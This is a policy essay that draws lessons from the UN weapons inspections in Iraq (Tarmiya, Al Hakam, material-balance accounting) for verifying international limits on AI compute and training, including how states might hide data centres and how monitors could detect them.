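# Lessons from the Iraq Weapons Inspections for Verifying International AI Agreements

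## Verification, the Iraq inspections and proposed AI agreements

Between 1991 and 2003 the United Nations sent inspectors into Iraq to check whether Saddam Hussein's government had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors could go almost anywhere without warning, access that no state has granted in a freely negotiated treaty. Even so, they needed more than four years to get Iraq to admit that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Nearly all of the weapons were gone by the time the United States invaded in March 2003, but the inspectors still could not say so with confidence.

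Researchers and some governments are discussing international agreements, especially between the United States and China, that would limit the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. Any state that signed one would want to check whether the others were complying, a process called verification. Few papers on AI verification discuss Iraq directly, although the inspections there were among the longest and best-documented attempts to verify compliance by a government determined to hide its activities.

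### What verification is for

The obvious purpose of verification is to catch violations early enough for the other parties to respond. How early depends on the breakout time, which is the time between a decision to violate and a result that matters militarily or strategically. If the breakout time is six months, a system that takes a year to detect a violation has failed.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. A government considering cheating weighs what it would gain against the penalty for being caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. A system that would catch only one violation in three can therefore deter a state, as long as the penalty is large and the state believes it would be imposed. Inspectors have some control over the chance of detection but almost none over the penalty.

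Verification also lets a state show that it is keeping its promises, so that its rivals do not assume the worst and abandon theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute that has not yet had formal peer review, builds its case on this point, arguing that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. It adds that refusing to cooperate can itself count against a state. In nuclear non-proliferation, other governments may presume a violation where inspectors cannot look, and an AI agreement could define obstruction as a breach. The Iraqi record suggests that presuming a violation is less reliable than it sounds, because Iraq kept obstructing inspectors in years when it had very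 little left to hide.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration (its own account of its relevant sites, materials, people and activities) is accurate, and they look for anything it leaves out. Tools that suit one of these jobs are poorly suited to the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material around the world, calls a declaration's accuracy "correctness" and its lack of omissions "completeness".

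Iraq's first declaration shows the difference between checking the weapons a state declares and finding those it doesn't. According to the United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events*, a Security Council resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of every banned item. The United Nations recorded that on 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 Scud-type missiles, and denied having any biological weapons programme. Inspectors could count the 53 missiles, but even a perfect count would not have revealed the 89 others that Iraq admitted to in March 1992. Because Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, its declaration gave them no biological weapons sites to visit.

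### The inspections, 1991 to 2003

UN Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to accept, unconditionally and under international supervision, the destruction or removal of its weapons of mass destruction, all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Long-term monitoring would follow. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the chemical, biological and missile work, and left the nuclear work to the IAEA. Economic sanctions were to stay until Iraq had complied. Iraq accepted on 6 April.

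The inspectors' legal rights came from an exchange of letters between the UN Secretary-General and the Iraqi foreign minister. The UN's *Juridical Yearbook* for 1991 dates the letters 6 May and 17 May, although UNSCOM's chronology has the agreement in force from 14 May. The letters gave inspectors freedom of movement inside Iraq without advance notice. Inspectors could enter any site or facility, above or below ground, including places that Iraq had never mentioned. They could ask for, examine and copy any record or data relevant to their work, and take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis.

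UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June 1991 and its first missile inspection three weeks later. It oversaw the destruction of large quantities of chemical agents and equipment between 1992 and 1994. Iraq rejected the long-term monitoring plan until November 1993. After Iraq accepted it, UNSCOM began to monitor declared factories that could serve both permitted and banned purposes. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan, and Iraq handed over many documents it had hidden. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, in the summer of 1996.

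UNSCOM's access got worse after that. Iraq kept teams out of several sites in 1996 and 1997, and in November 1997 it ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave. By September 1998 it had suspended cooperation. On 15 December 1998 Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported to the Security Council that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began bombing within hours.

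UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, but Iraq refused to admit the new body for almost three years. In Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, the Council deplored Iraq's incomplete disclosures and obstruction of access. It also strengthened the inspectors' rights, adding the right to interview any official in private at a place of the inspectors' choosing (text distributed by USINFO, a US government information service, 2002). UNMOVIC and the IAEA worked in Iraq from late November 2002 until March 2003, found no usable weapons of mass destruction, and withdrew shortly before the invasion.

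The occupying powers then ran their own search through the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people. The group faced no obstruction from a hostile government and had access to captured documents and prisoners. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, delivered its main report in the autumn of 2004. The group found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had given up biological weapons by about 1996. Duelfer also judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the ability to start again once sanctions ended. If the report is right, the inspections and sanctions together had achieved most of what Resolution 687 demanded, but nobody outside Iraq had been able to prove it.

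### What an AI agreement would limit

The systems at issue are very large AI models. A model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers that a developer sets by training. During training, specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data, and a program adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. Producing each answer takes more computation, called inference. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time.

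Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, on the theory that bigger runs yield more capable and less predictable models. Others would not restrict training but would require tests before wide release. In an example from Baker and colleagues, every future frontier model must be tested for how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicate an unmanageable risk, the developer must deal with it and show through further tests that it has done so before large-scale deployment. A newer concern is AI systems that do AI research themselves, writing the code and running the experiments that lead to their successors. An agreement could try to slow this process, for instance by limiting the computing power such systems may use, so that people have time to check each generation before the next one arrives.

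These limits look quite different, but all of them come back to compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. The size of a training run is roughly

*operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × running time.*

If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 1,000 chips the same run would take nearly two and a half years. Anyone who wants a frontier model soon therefore needs many chips for a long time. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and they sit in buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Proposals centre on compute mainly because chips have these physical traits, while anyone who holds model weights can copy them like any other file.

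Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly so that verification does not affect smaller projects. Their scheme would not cover automated research that used less computing power, or a stolen model running on a modest number of machines.

They also acknowledge that checking compliance with a technical rule is different from checking that the rule does any good. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, and the model might still be dangerous. Similarly, Resolution 687's 150-kilometre limit on missile range gave inspectors something to measure, but it was a proxy for the threat that Iraq posed to its neighbours.

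Baker and colleagues divide verification much as the IAEA does, but apply the division to uses of compute. For declared uses, verifiers have to confirm that the developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims. They also have to confirm that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, for example that a safety test gave the result the developer reported. For undeclared uses, verifiers have to account for all activity at known data centres and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered across many places.

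Under this scheme, an undeclared use can happen at a declared site. A state could list a data centre, admit inspectors and still run a forbidden project there at night between permitted ones. The nearest Iraqi equivalent is a dual-use factory that could make animal feed or vaccines as well as weapons. A hidden data centre corresponds to an undeclared plant. Inspectors need different evidence for the two problems, because even good records from a known building give them no information about one they have never heard of.

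Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on hardware in or beside the chips, and they expect that a determined state could evade the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if employees were loyal or frightened. If an AI agreement came into force soon, its inspectors would therefore rely heavily on methods similar to UNSCOM's.

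### Talks between the United States and China, to December 2026

No such agreement is close. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, took the much smaller step of agreeing to set up an official dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) wrote that enforceable, mutually binding agreements were probably out of reach for now. He recommended "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons while the two trade testing methods and learn what the other is doing. He argued that American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance that some risk was under control, but that in conversation they would often be able to tell whether serious thought lay behind it. Such conversations would provide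 useful information but would fall well short of verification.

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. He described this as a channel for communication, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported, and the Americans kept their export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Within a week Xi had visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

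The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have announced the channel's opening since.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the talks would cover sharing testing methods and a direct line for alerts. The public results were less specific. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what these would contain or when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that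 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The status of that understanding is doubtful. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The same article raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It also noted that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a promise would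 be harder to check than a cap on training, since inspectors could not tell from a data centre's electricity use who gave an order.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no verified limits on AI. American restrictions on chip sales constrain what Chinese developers can build, but Washington imposes them without Beijing's agreement. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the group's leaders to adopt an AI safety pact in Manchester in November 2027. The Greek site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relayed a Politico report that few people knew what form the pact would take, and that it would need the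 approval of both Washington and Beijing.

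## The hidden uranium plant at Tarmiya and the search for hidden data centres

When Iraq declared its nuclear sites on 27 April 1991, it listed little beyond Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA had already been inspecting twice a year. It left out Tarmiya, an industrial site north of the capital, where it had spent more than three years and several billion dollars on a plant to enrich uranium for bombs. Western analysts had studied images of Tarmiya before the war and thought it unimportant. A plan to find secret AI data centres from space needs a reason to expect that they would be easier to recognise.

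### Why Tarmiya looked unimportant

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, but a bomb needs a high share of the slightly lighter uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the team that ran the inspections, the IAEA's first inspectors went to Iraq hoping to trace a suspected enrichment programme based on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Iraq did have a small centrifuge programme, but it relied mainly on calutrons, machines that the United States had used in the 1940s for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned.

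A calutron turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. Atoms with the same charge and energy follow circles whose radius grows with the square root of their mass, so uranium-238 swings wider than uranium-235 by a factor of √(238/235), or about 0.6 per cent. On a circle 1.2 metres in radius, the two kinds of atom land about 15 millimetres apart after half a turn, and a pocket at each spot collects them. The method needs huge magnets and a great deal of electricity, and IAEA inspectors estimated that each machine produced only about a gram of highly enriched uranium a day.

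Iraqi engineers had studied enrichment plants abroad so that they could make their own look different. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, drew on a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to explain how they disguised Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a large, guarded military zone. Its electricity came through a buried 30-kilovolt cable, rather than overhead lines, from a 150-megawatt (MW) substation several kilometres away. Iraqi officials also knew roughly what American satellites could see, since the United States had shared imagery with them during the Iran-Iraq War. Nearly all US photo-interpreters were unfamiliar with calutrons, so they would have learned little even from a good photograph of the buildings.

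### The truck chase of June 1991

The first inspection team reached Tarmiya on 20 May 1991. Coalition aircraft had bombed it during the war, and the Iraqis had since stripped the buildings. They told the team the plant made transformers. Thorne wrote that the inspectors noticed the huge electrical load and the many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that story. The team left knowing something was wrong but not what the plant was for.

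The answer came from several sources over the next five weeks. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. American analysts had been puzzling over images of saucer-shaped objects, and a human source gave the inspectors information that helped to identify them as calutron magnets. Veterans of the American calutron programme then studied the photographs the first team had taken inside Tarmiya.

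A second team went back on 24 June, and this time the layout made sense, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). The main hall had a power supply of more than 100 MW, cooled and purified water, heavy cranes, and platforms with room for about a hundred separators. A smaller hall had a supply of about 40 MW. Together they come close to the 150 MW of the substation in Tucker's account. Another building had air filters so large that the inspectors thought Iraq wanted both to save valuable uranium and to stop telltale traces escaping.

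Meanwhile, Iraq was moving the equipment. Iraqi guards turned inspectors away from the Abu Ghraib barracks on 23 and 25 June and let them in on the 26th, after the equipment had gone, according to a caption in the UN's *Field Coverage*, an archive of news photographs. American satellites followed the trucks to a military site in Fallujah, and UNSCOM's headquarters sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived without warning on 28 June. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads uncovered, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The Security Council decided that day to send a mission to Baghdad, according to *United Nations Report, Friday, June 28* (1991). On 7 July Iraq admitted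 to working on three methods of enrichment, including calutrons.

American analysts could not tell Tarmiya's purpose from satellite images while Iraq was building it. Once they knew what its magnets were, they tracked them across the country by satellite within days, with cameras no better than before. They had been looking for plants like those in the United States and the Soviet Union. Tucker calls this "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other countries will do things as one's own does, and Thorne advised those working against the spread of nuclear weapons to keep an open mind. Cost also contributed to the failure, because calutrons were a poor choice for any country that cared about expense, and Iraq did not.

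Even inside the plant, inspectors misjudged part of what they saw. They concluded that Tarmiya had never operated and was 6 to 18 months from starting. Thirteen years later, the Iraq Survey Group reported in *Nuclear*, a chapter of its main report, that eight of Tarmiya's separators had been working in 1991, although the whole programme had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium.

### What Tarmiya's power supply could run today

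Neither Tucker nor Thorne was writing about AI, so applying the Tarmiya case to data centres is an inference. Inspectors first became suspicious of the plant because of its electrical load, and a large AI cluster also uses so much electricity that its consumption is hard to explain away.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) lists xAI's Colossus in Memphis as the largest cluster it identified, with about 200,000 chips and 300 MW of power. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, the power supply at Tarmiya could have run about 100,000 chips.

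Newer chips use more power each but do much more computing. Suppose that a chip bought in 2026 needs 2 kilowatts with overheads and performs 2.5 times as many operations a second as an older one, which is roughly what Nvidia's published specifications for its Blackwell generation imply. Tarmiya's 150 MW would then power only 75,000 chips, but they would do nearly twice as much computing as the 100,000 older ones. Wasil, Reed and colleagues put the largest training runs in 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, as in the earlier example, the older cluster would finish such a run in about three days and the newer one in a day and a half.

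A state willing to wait could use a much smaller site. The table gives the chips and power needed to complete a run in 90 days, under the same assumptions.

| Size of training run (operations) | Chips of 2025 | Power | Chips of 2026 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 5 MW | 1,300 | 3 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 48 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 160,000 | 240 MW | 64,000 | 130 MW |
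| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 480 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |

In 1991, IAEA inspectors thought the 7.4 MW power supply to one physics laboratory building at Tuwaitha was far too large for the building's size and stated purpose. With 2026 chips, that supply would be more than enough for a 90-day AI training run as large as any in 2024. A commercial data centre with the same supply would look ordinary today.

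### What each signal can reveal

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, assuming that a state is trying to hide them. Five need little or no cooperation from that state. Of these, satellites and energy monitoring are the most relevant to Tarmiya.

**Power.** Wasil and colleagues suggest that monitors could get grid data through espionage or by placing devices that measure grid activity, then estimate a site's computing from its energy use. They concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. On the figures above, a 2026 chip also performs nearly twice as many operations per unit of electricity as a 2025 one, so a meter reading leaves the amount of computing uncertain by about a factor of two. The uncertainty grows if monitors don't know whether the chips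 were training a model, serving customers or sitting idle.

National statistics would be even less useful. A 150 MW site running all year consumes about 1.3 terawatt-hours, or about one part in 7,600 of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates annually. Monitors would have to examine individual sites, and at Tarmiya the buried cable hid the evidence they would have wanted.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is hard to mask. Removing 150 MW of heat by evaporating water would take about 5,400 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. Air cooling would require long rows of fans and chillers, which commercial satellites can photograph in fine detail.

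Analysts can tell from a site's heat that it is operating, but they learn much less about what it is doing. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former director of the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq, gives an example from 1979, when the United States could tell from thermal imagery that a South African enrichment plant was running but not how well. He also describes how thermal images disproved a claim in 2002, when inspectors were shut out of Iraq. Human sources had said that the generators in an underground power station near Mosul had been removed to make room for nuclear work. The station used off-peak electricity to pump cold water up to a hilltop reservoir, then released it through turbines when demand rose. The images showed that the hilltop water was as cold as the discharge from the nearby dam, while the surface of the main reservoir was hot from the summer sun,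 so the pumps were evidently still working.

The analysts at Mosul had a location, a specific allegation and a physical test that could prove it wrong. Analysts looking at a warm building of unknown purpose would have none of these. They could probably tell a large data centre from a steelworks, but heat from a forbidden training run would look the same as heat from a permitted one.

Large data centres take many months to build, and satellites pass over the sites throughout. Satellites also had more than three years to observe Tarmiya being built, so watching construction only helps if analysts know what to look for. Monitors of an AI agreement could learn this by studying thousands of legitimate data centres, whereas almost nobody in the 1980s had seen a working calutron plant. But having so many legitimate data centres also makes a secret one easier to hide.

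The number of innocent buildings also matters. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that might house a large cluster, and one of them does. A screening method that catches nine in ten hidden sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent ones would produce about 40 false alarms for one real target. Inspectors can deal with 40 false alarms if they have the right to visit. When American satellites showed what looked like undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base in July 1991, a team set out within 48 hours and found decoys. No AI agreement yet gives anyone the right to make such visits, and other governments would soon stop listening to one that accused a rival 40 times based on satellite photographs.

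**Chip purchases.** Wasil and colleagues propose that governments compare imports of AI chips with the known needs of declared data centres. Domestic manufacture weakens this method, and using older chips avoids it. Iraq disguised its calutron magnets by importing them as rough castings from a European foundry and finishing them at home. Tracing chips through sellers' records is a separate and probably stronger check.

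These signals are most useful in combination, because hiding one can strengthen another. A state that relied on older chips might not show up in recent trade records, but it would need more electricity and cooling for the same computing. Similarly, Iraq chose an enrichment method that analysts didn't expect, but the method's heavy use of electricity first made inspectors doubt the transformer story.

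### Would a violator need a huge site?

In early 2025 there was a strong argument for the optimistic view that dangerous AI requires sites too large to hide. Pilz et al. found that the power needs of the leading clusters had been doubling every year. If that trend held, the largest site would have needed about 600 MW in March 2026 and 850 MW by September, nearly six times Tarmiya's supply. A government trying to match the frontier in secret would have to hide as much electricity demand as that of a large city.

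This argument could become weaker if an agreement succeeded. If every party kept its training runs below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a violator would gain an advantage from a run only a few times larger, which would not need an 850 MW site. At five times the limit, a 90-day run on 2026 chips would take about 130 MW, slightly less than Tarmiya had. If the limit were 10<sup>25</sup>, a run at five times the limit would take about 13 MW.

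Better training methods reduce the requirement further. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about an eighth as many two years later, and the site for a 90-day run would shrink from 26 MW to about 3 MW, even with the same chips. The estimate has a wide margin of error and covers performance on text prediction, which is an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities. But the trend is clear enough that any fixed size threshold for satellite searches would become less useful every year.

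A violator could also divide the work among several sites. Chips training a single model usually combine their results every few seconds, so developers keep them close together on very fast links. Researchers have found ways for separate groups of chips to combine results less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines in several countries. That model was very small by frontier standards, but Google had already trained its much larger Gemini Ultra across more than one of its own data centres.

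Twenty sites of 7.5 MW would together match Tarmiya's supply, and each would be about the size of that one laboratory load at Tuwaitha. Dispersal also makes the violator's work harder, because each site needs staff, equipment and a power connection. If monitors had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each site in a given year, they would have a 64 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the twenty. At 2 per cent per site, that chance would drop to 33 per cent. Spreading the work out therefore helps the violator only if small sites are much harder to notice than a large one, which they probably are. Monitors who found one would also struggle to prove that a few thousand chips were part of something bigger.

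Iraq dispersed its programmes as well. Tucker wrote that only "saturation" monitoring, far beyond the UN's means, could have forced Iraq to keep moving hidden equipment, which would have raised the odds of catching it. Inspectors had never entered most of the country's buildings.

Spreading some kinds of forbidden work across many sites would barely hinder it. If an agreement restricted the use of AI systems for AI research, a violator could run many copies of an existing model on separate groups of chips that would rarely need to communicate.

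The simplest place to hide a cluster may be inside a facility that already has a good reason to use power. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that states could disguise data centres as other energy-intensive sites. An existing data centre would hide a cluster even better, since monitors would expect to find both heat and chips there. From outside, an extra 20 MW at a 300 MW site could be mistaken for a busy month. On site, inspectors would need to know what the legitimate business normally looks like. Kelley recalls that the IAEA's team brought in an American dam engineer to check rumours that a huge dam under construction near Mosul was cover for nuclear building work, and that the engineer found nothing suspicious. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand smelters, cryptocurrency mines and commercial cloud services as well as people who understand AI.

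Iraq's centrifuge programme should worry AI monitors most, because centrifuges need far less electricity than calutrons for the same amount of enrichment. Western governments knew before 1991 that Iraq was working on centrifuges, yet the Iraq Survey Group recorded that the research site at Rashdiya, in Baghdad, and the planned production site at Al Furat were "neither found nor targeted" in the 1991 war. Both sites were small or unfinished, and Iraq had only a single centrifuge running on a test stand, so the threat was still some way off. In 2025 a frontier training cluster was, like a calutron plant, hard to power discreetly. But each improvement in chips and training methods reduces the power needed to train a given model, which brings a violator's site closer in size to Rashdiya.

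## False declarations about Al Hakam and what accounting revealed

Unlike Tarmiya, Al Hakam appeared in Iraq's declarations. In May 1991 Iraq listed the plant, which stood alone in the desert west of Baghdad, as a civilian biological site that would make vaccines or protein for animal feed. The plant was actually built to produce agents for biological weapons. Inspectors first visited in September 1991, but Iraq maintained this false account until July 1995.

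According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), the intelligence tips that foreign governments passed to inspectors led to no site that had belonged to the programme, and none of them concerned Al Hakam. The first team to visit found the plant odd because air-defence units surrounded it, some buildings resembled bunkers, and animal feed seemed a poor reason to have built it so quickly. But the one laboratory that tested the team's samples found no trace of biological agents. Inspectors also doubted that anyone would grow dangerous organisms in a plant with so little protection for its workers, but Iraq had accepted that risk. This was the same "mirror-imaging" that had misled analysts at Tarmiya. UNSCOM went back only once in 1992 and once in 1993, and it eventually disproved Iraq's account by checking it against purchase records, staff lists and equipment.

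### Seven accounts in four years

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all of Iraq's banned programmes. Iraq submitted three biological declarations under that title, and gave other accounts before and between them.

| Date | Iraq's account | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | No biological weapons programme | Deadline under Resolution 687 |
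| August 1991 | Military research at one site, Salman Pak | First biological inspection |
| May 1992 | Defensive research by ten people | First "full, final and complete" disclosure |
| March 1995 | The same | UNSCOM is asking about imports |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme, with production at Al Hakam, but no weapons | UNSCOM has published its findings on imports |
| 4 August 1995 | The July account, in writing | Iraq is threatening to end cooperation |
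| 17 August 1995 | Filled bombs and missile warheads, more agents and more sites | Hussein Kamel has fled to Jordan |

Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". When inspectors produced proof of something, Iraq admitted only what had been proved and described the admission as complete. Its officials tried to work out what the inspectors already knew and wrote their declarations to match, so the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. In response, UNSCOM and the IAEA stopped telling Iraq everything they knew.

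UNSCOM also had to convince the Security Council that Iraq was lying, so in April 1995 it published the amount of imported material that Iraq could not explain. In July Iraq drafted a new declaration. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that inspectors strongly suspected Iraq had manipulated its production and consumption figures to account for the missing material. If so, UNSCOM had given Iraq the total its new figures needed to reach. The inspectors urged Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August and withdrew it within two weeks.

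### The missing 17 tonnes

Growth media is the nutrient material on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, and a weapons plant needs far more. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological work. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, the review included an attempt at a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can show that it used, destroyed or kept:

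*unexplained amount = amount imported − amount still in store − legitimate use.*

Western suppliers had told UNSCOM how much they had sold, so Iraq could not revise the first figure.

UNSCOM reported the results to the Security Council in April 1995. A state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988. Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said the agency had bought the media for hospitals and ordered too much by mistake. But Iraq's own declarations put hospital use at less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Even if hospitals had used only this shipment from 1989 to 1994, they would have used up at most 1.2 tonnes, leaving almost 16 tonnes unexplained.

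Iraq next claimed that it had sent the 17 tonnes of media to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. That would mean it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had tried to replace the losses, although 22 tonnes of similar material was in storage. Hospital laboratories buy media in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. UNSCOM also had evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the supposed ordering mistake would have had to happen repeatedly while the health ministry went on ordering small packs. Iraq presented documents to show that the media had reached a health ministry store, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

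The list of ten staff was also unconvincing. Tucker reports that UNSCOM noticed it named top officials and technical staff but no middle managers. UNSCOM eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

Some of the equipment didn't suit the products Iraq named. The original design for Al Hakam included expensive air filtration for an animal house, which a feed plant would not need. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had bought four machines for filling containers, Iraq said they were for a previously unmentioned pesticide project at Salman Pak. It added that bombing had destroyed the machines, although it had earlier said it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing began. Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer states where goods will go, to hide that a piece of production equipment was meant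 for Al Hakam.

### What the contradictions could prove

If Iraq had refused to discuss the growth media, UNSCOM would have known only that Iraq had bought a great deal of it. Because Iraq said the media was for hospitals, UNSCOM could check how much hospitals used, what size of pack they bought and where the riots had been. Iraq also had to make each later account fit the earlier ones or explain the change.

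This works only if inspectors have independent information. UNSCOM's chairman sent the Security Council a report reviewing the commission's own record, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). In it, UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its early favourable conclusions had generally come from taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

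A discrepancy in the accounting shows that an explanation is false, but inspectors still have to find the true one. UNSCOM had argued that a dryer at Al Hakam was unsuitable for making the pesticide that Iraq claimed to produce there, and better suited to making a weapon. Inspectors tested the plant's dryers in 1996 and found no trace of biological agents, and UNMOVIC later reported no evidence that Iraq had produced dried bacterial agents. UNSCOM was right that Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant, but it was probably wrong about the dryer.

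Inspectors also could not tell from the missing media where Iraq had used it. Iraq had made agents at two civilian sites as well, a vaccine factory and an agricultural research centre. Inspectors had visited both but learned of this only after Kamel defected.

The accounting's contribution to the admission of July 1995 is also uncertain. UNMOVIC gives it some of the credit, but Iraq was bargaining at the time. The June report from the United Nations (1995) records an Iraqi offer to resolve the biological questions once UNSCOM had closed all its other files. At the end of June the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman that the report was positive enough for Iraq to address the subject. Iraq probably talked because it hoped for sanctions relief and UNSCOM's published figures had made denial useless for getting it. Even then its account was incomplete. In December the United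 Nations (1995) reported that Iraq's latest declarations were "not close to meeting" UNSCOM's requirements.

### What a state would declare about its chips

Iraq also told inspectors that it had imported 103 vials of bacteria, and it handed over 90 of them unopened. The count had limited value, because bacteria multiply and someone could have spread the contents of the other 13 anywhere. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for them fully. Growth media doesn't multiply, so UNSCOM could draw up a balance for it. By inference, AI model weights are like the bacteria and chips are like the growth media.

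Baker and colleagues would require organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips to declare which clusters they own and what they run on them. The declarations of what they run would include model weights, training data, code, intermediate results and figures on how heavily they used the hardware. Companies guard this information closely, so they would submit it through systems that let verifiers run agreed tests without seeing the contents. The locations of clusters are less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

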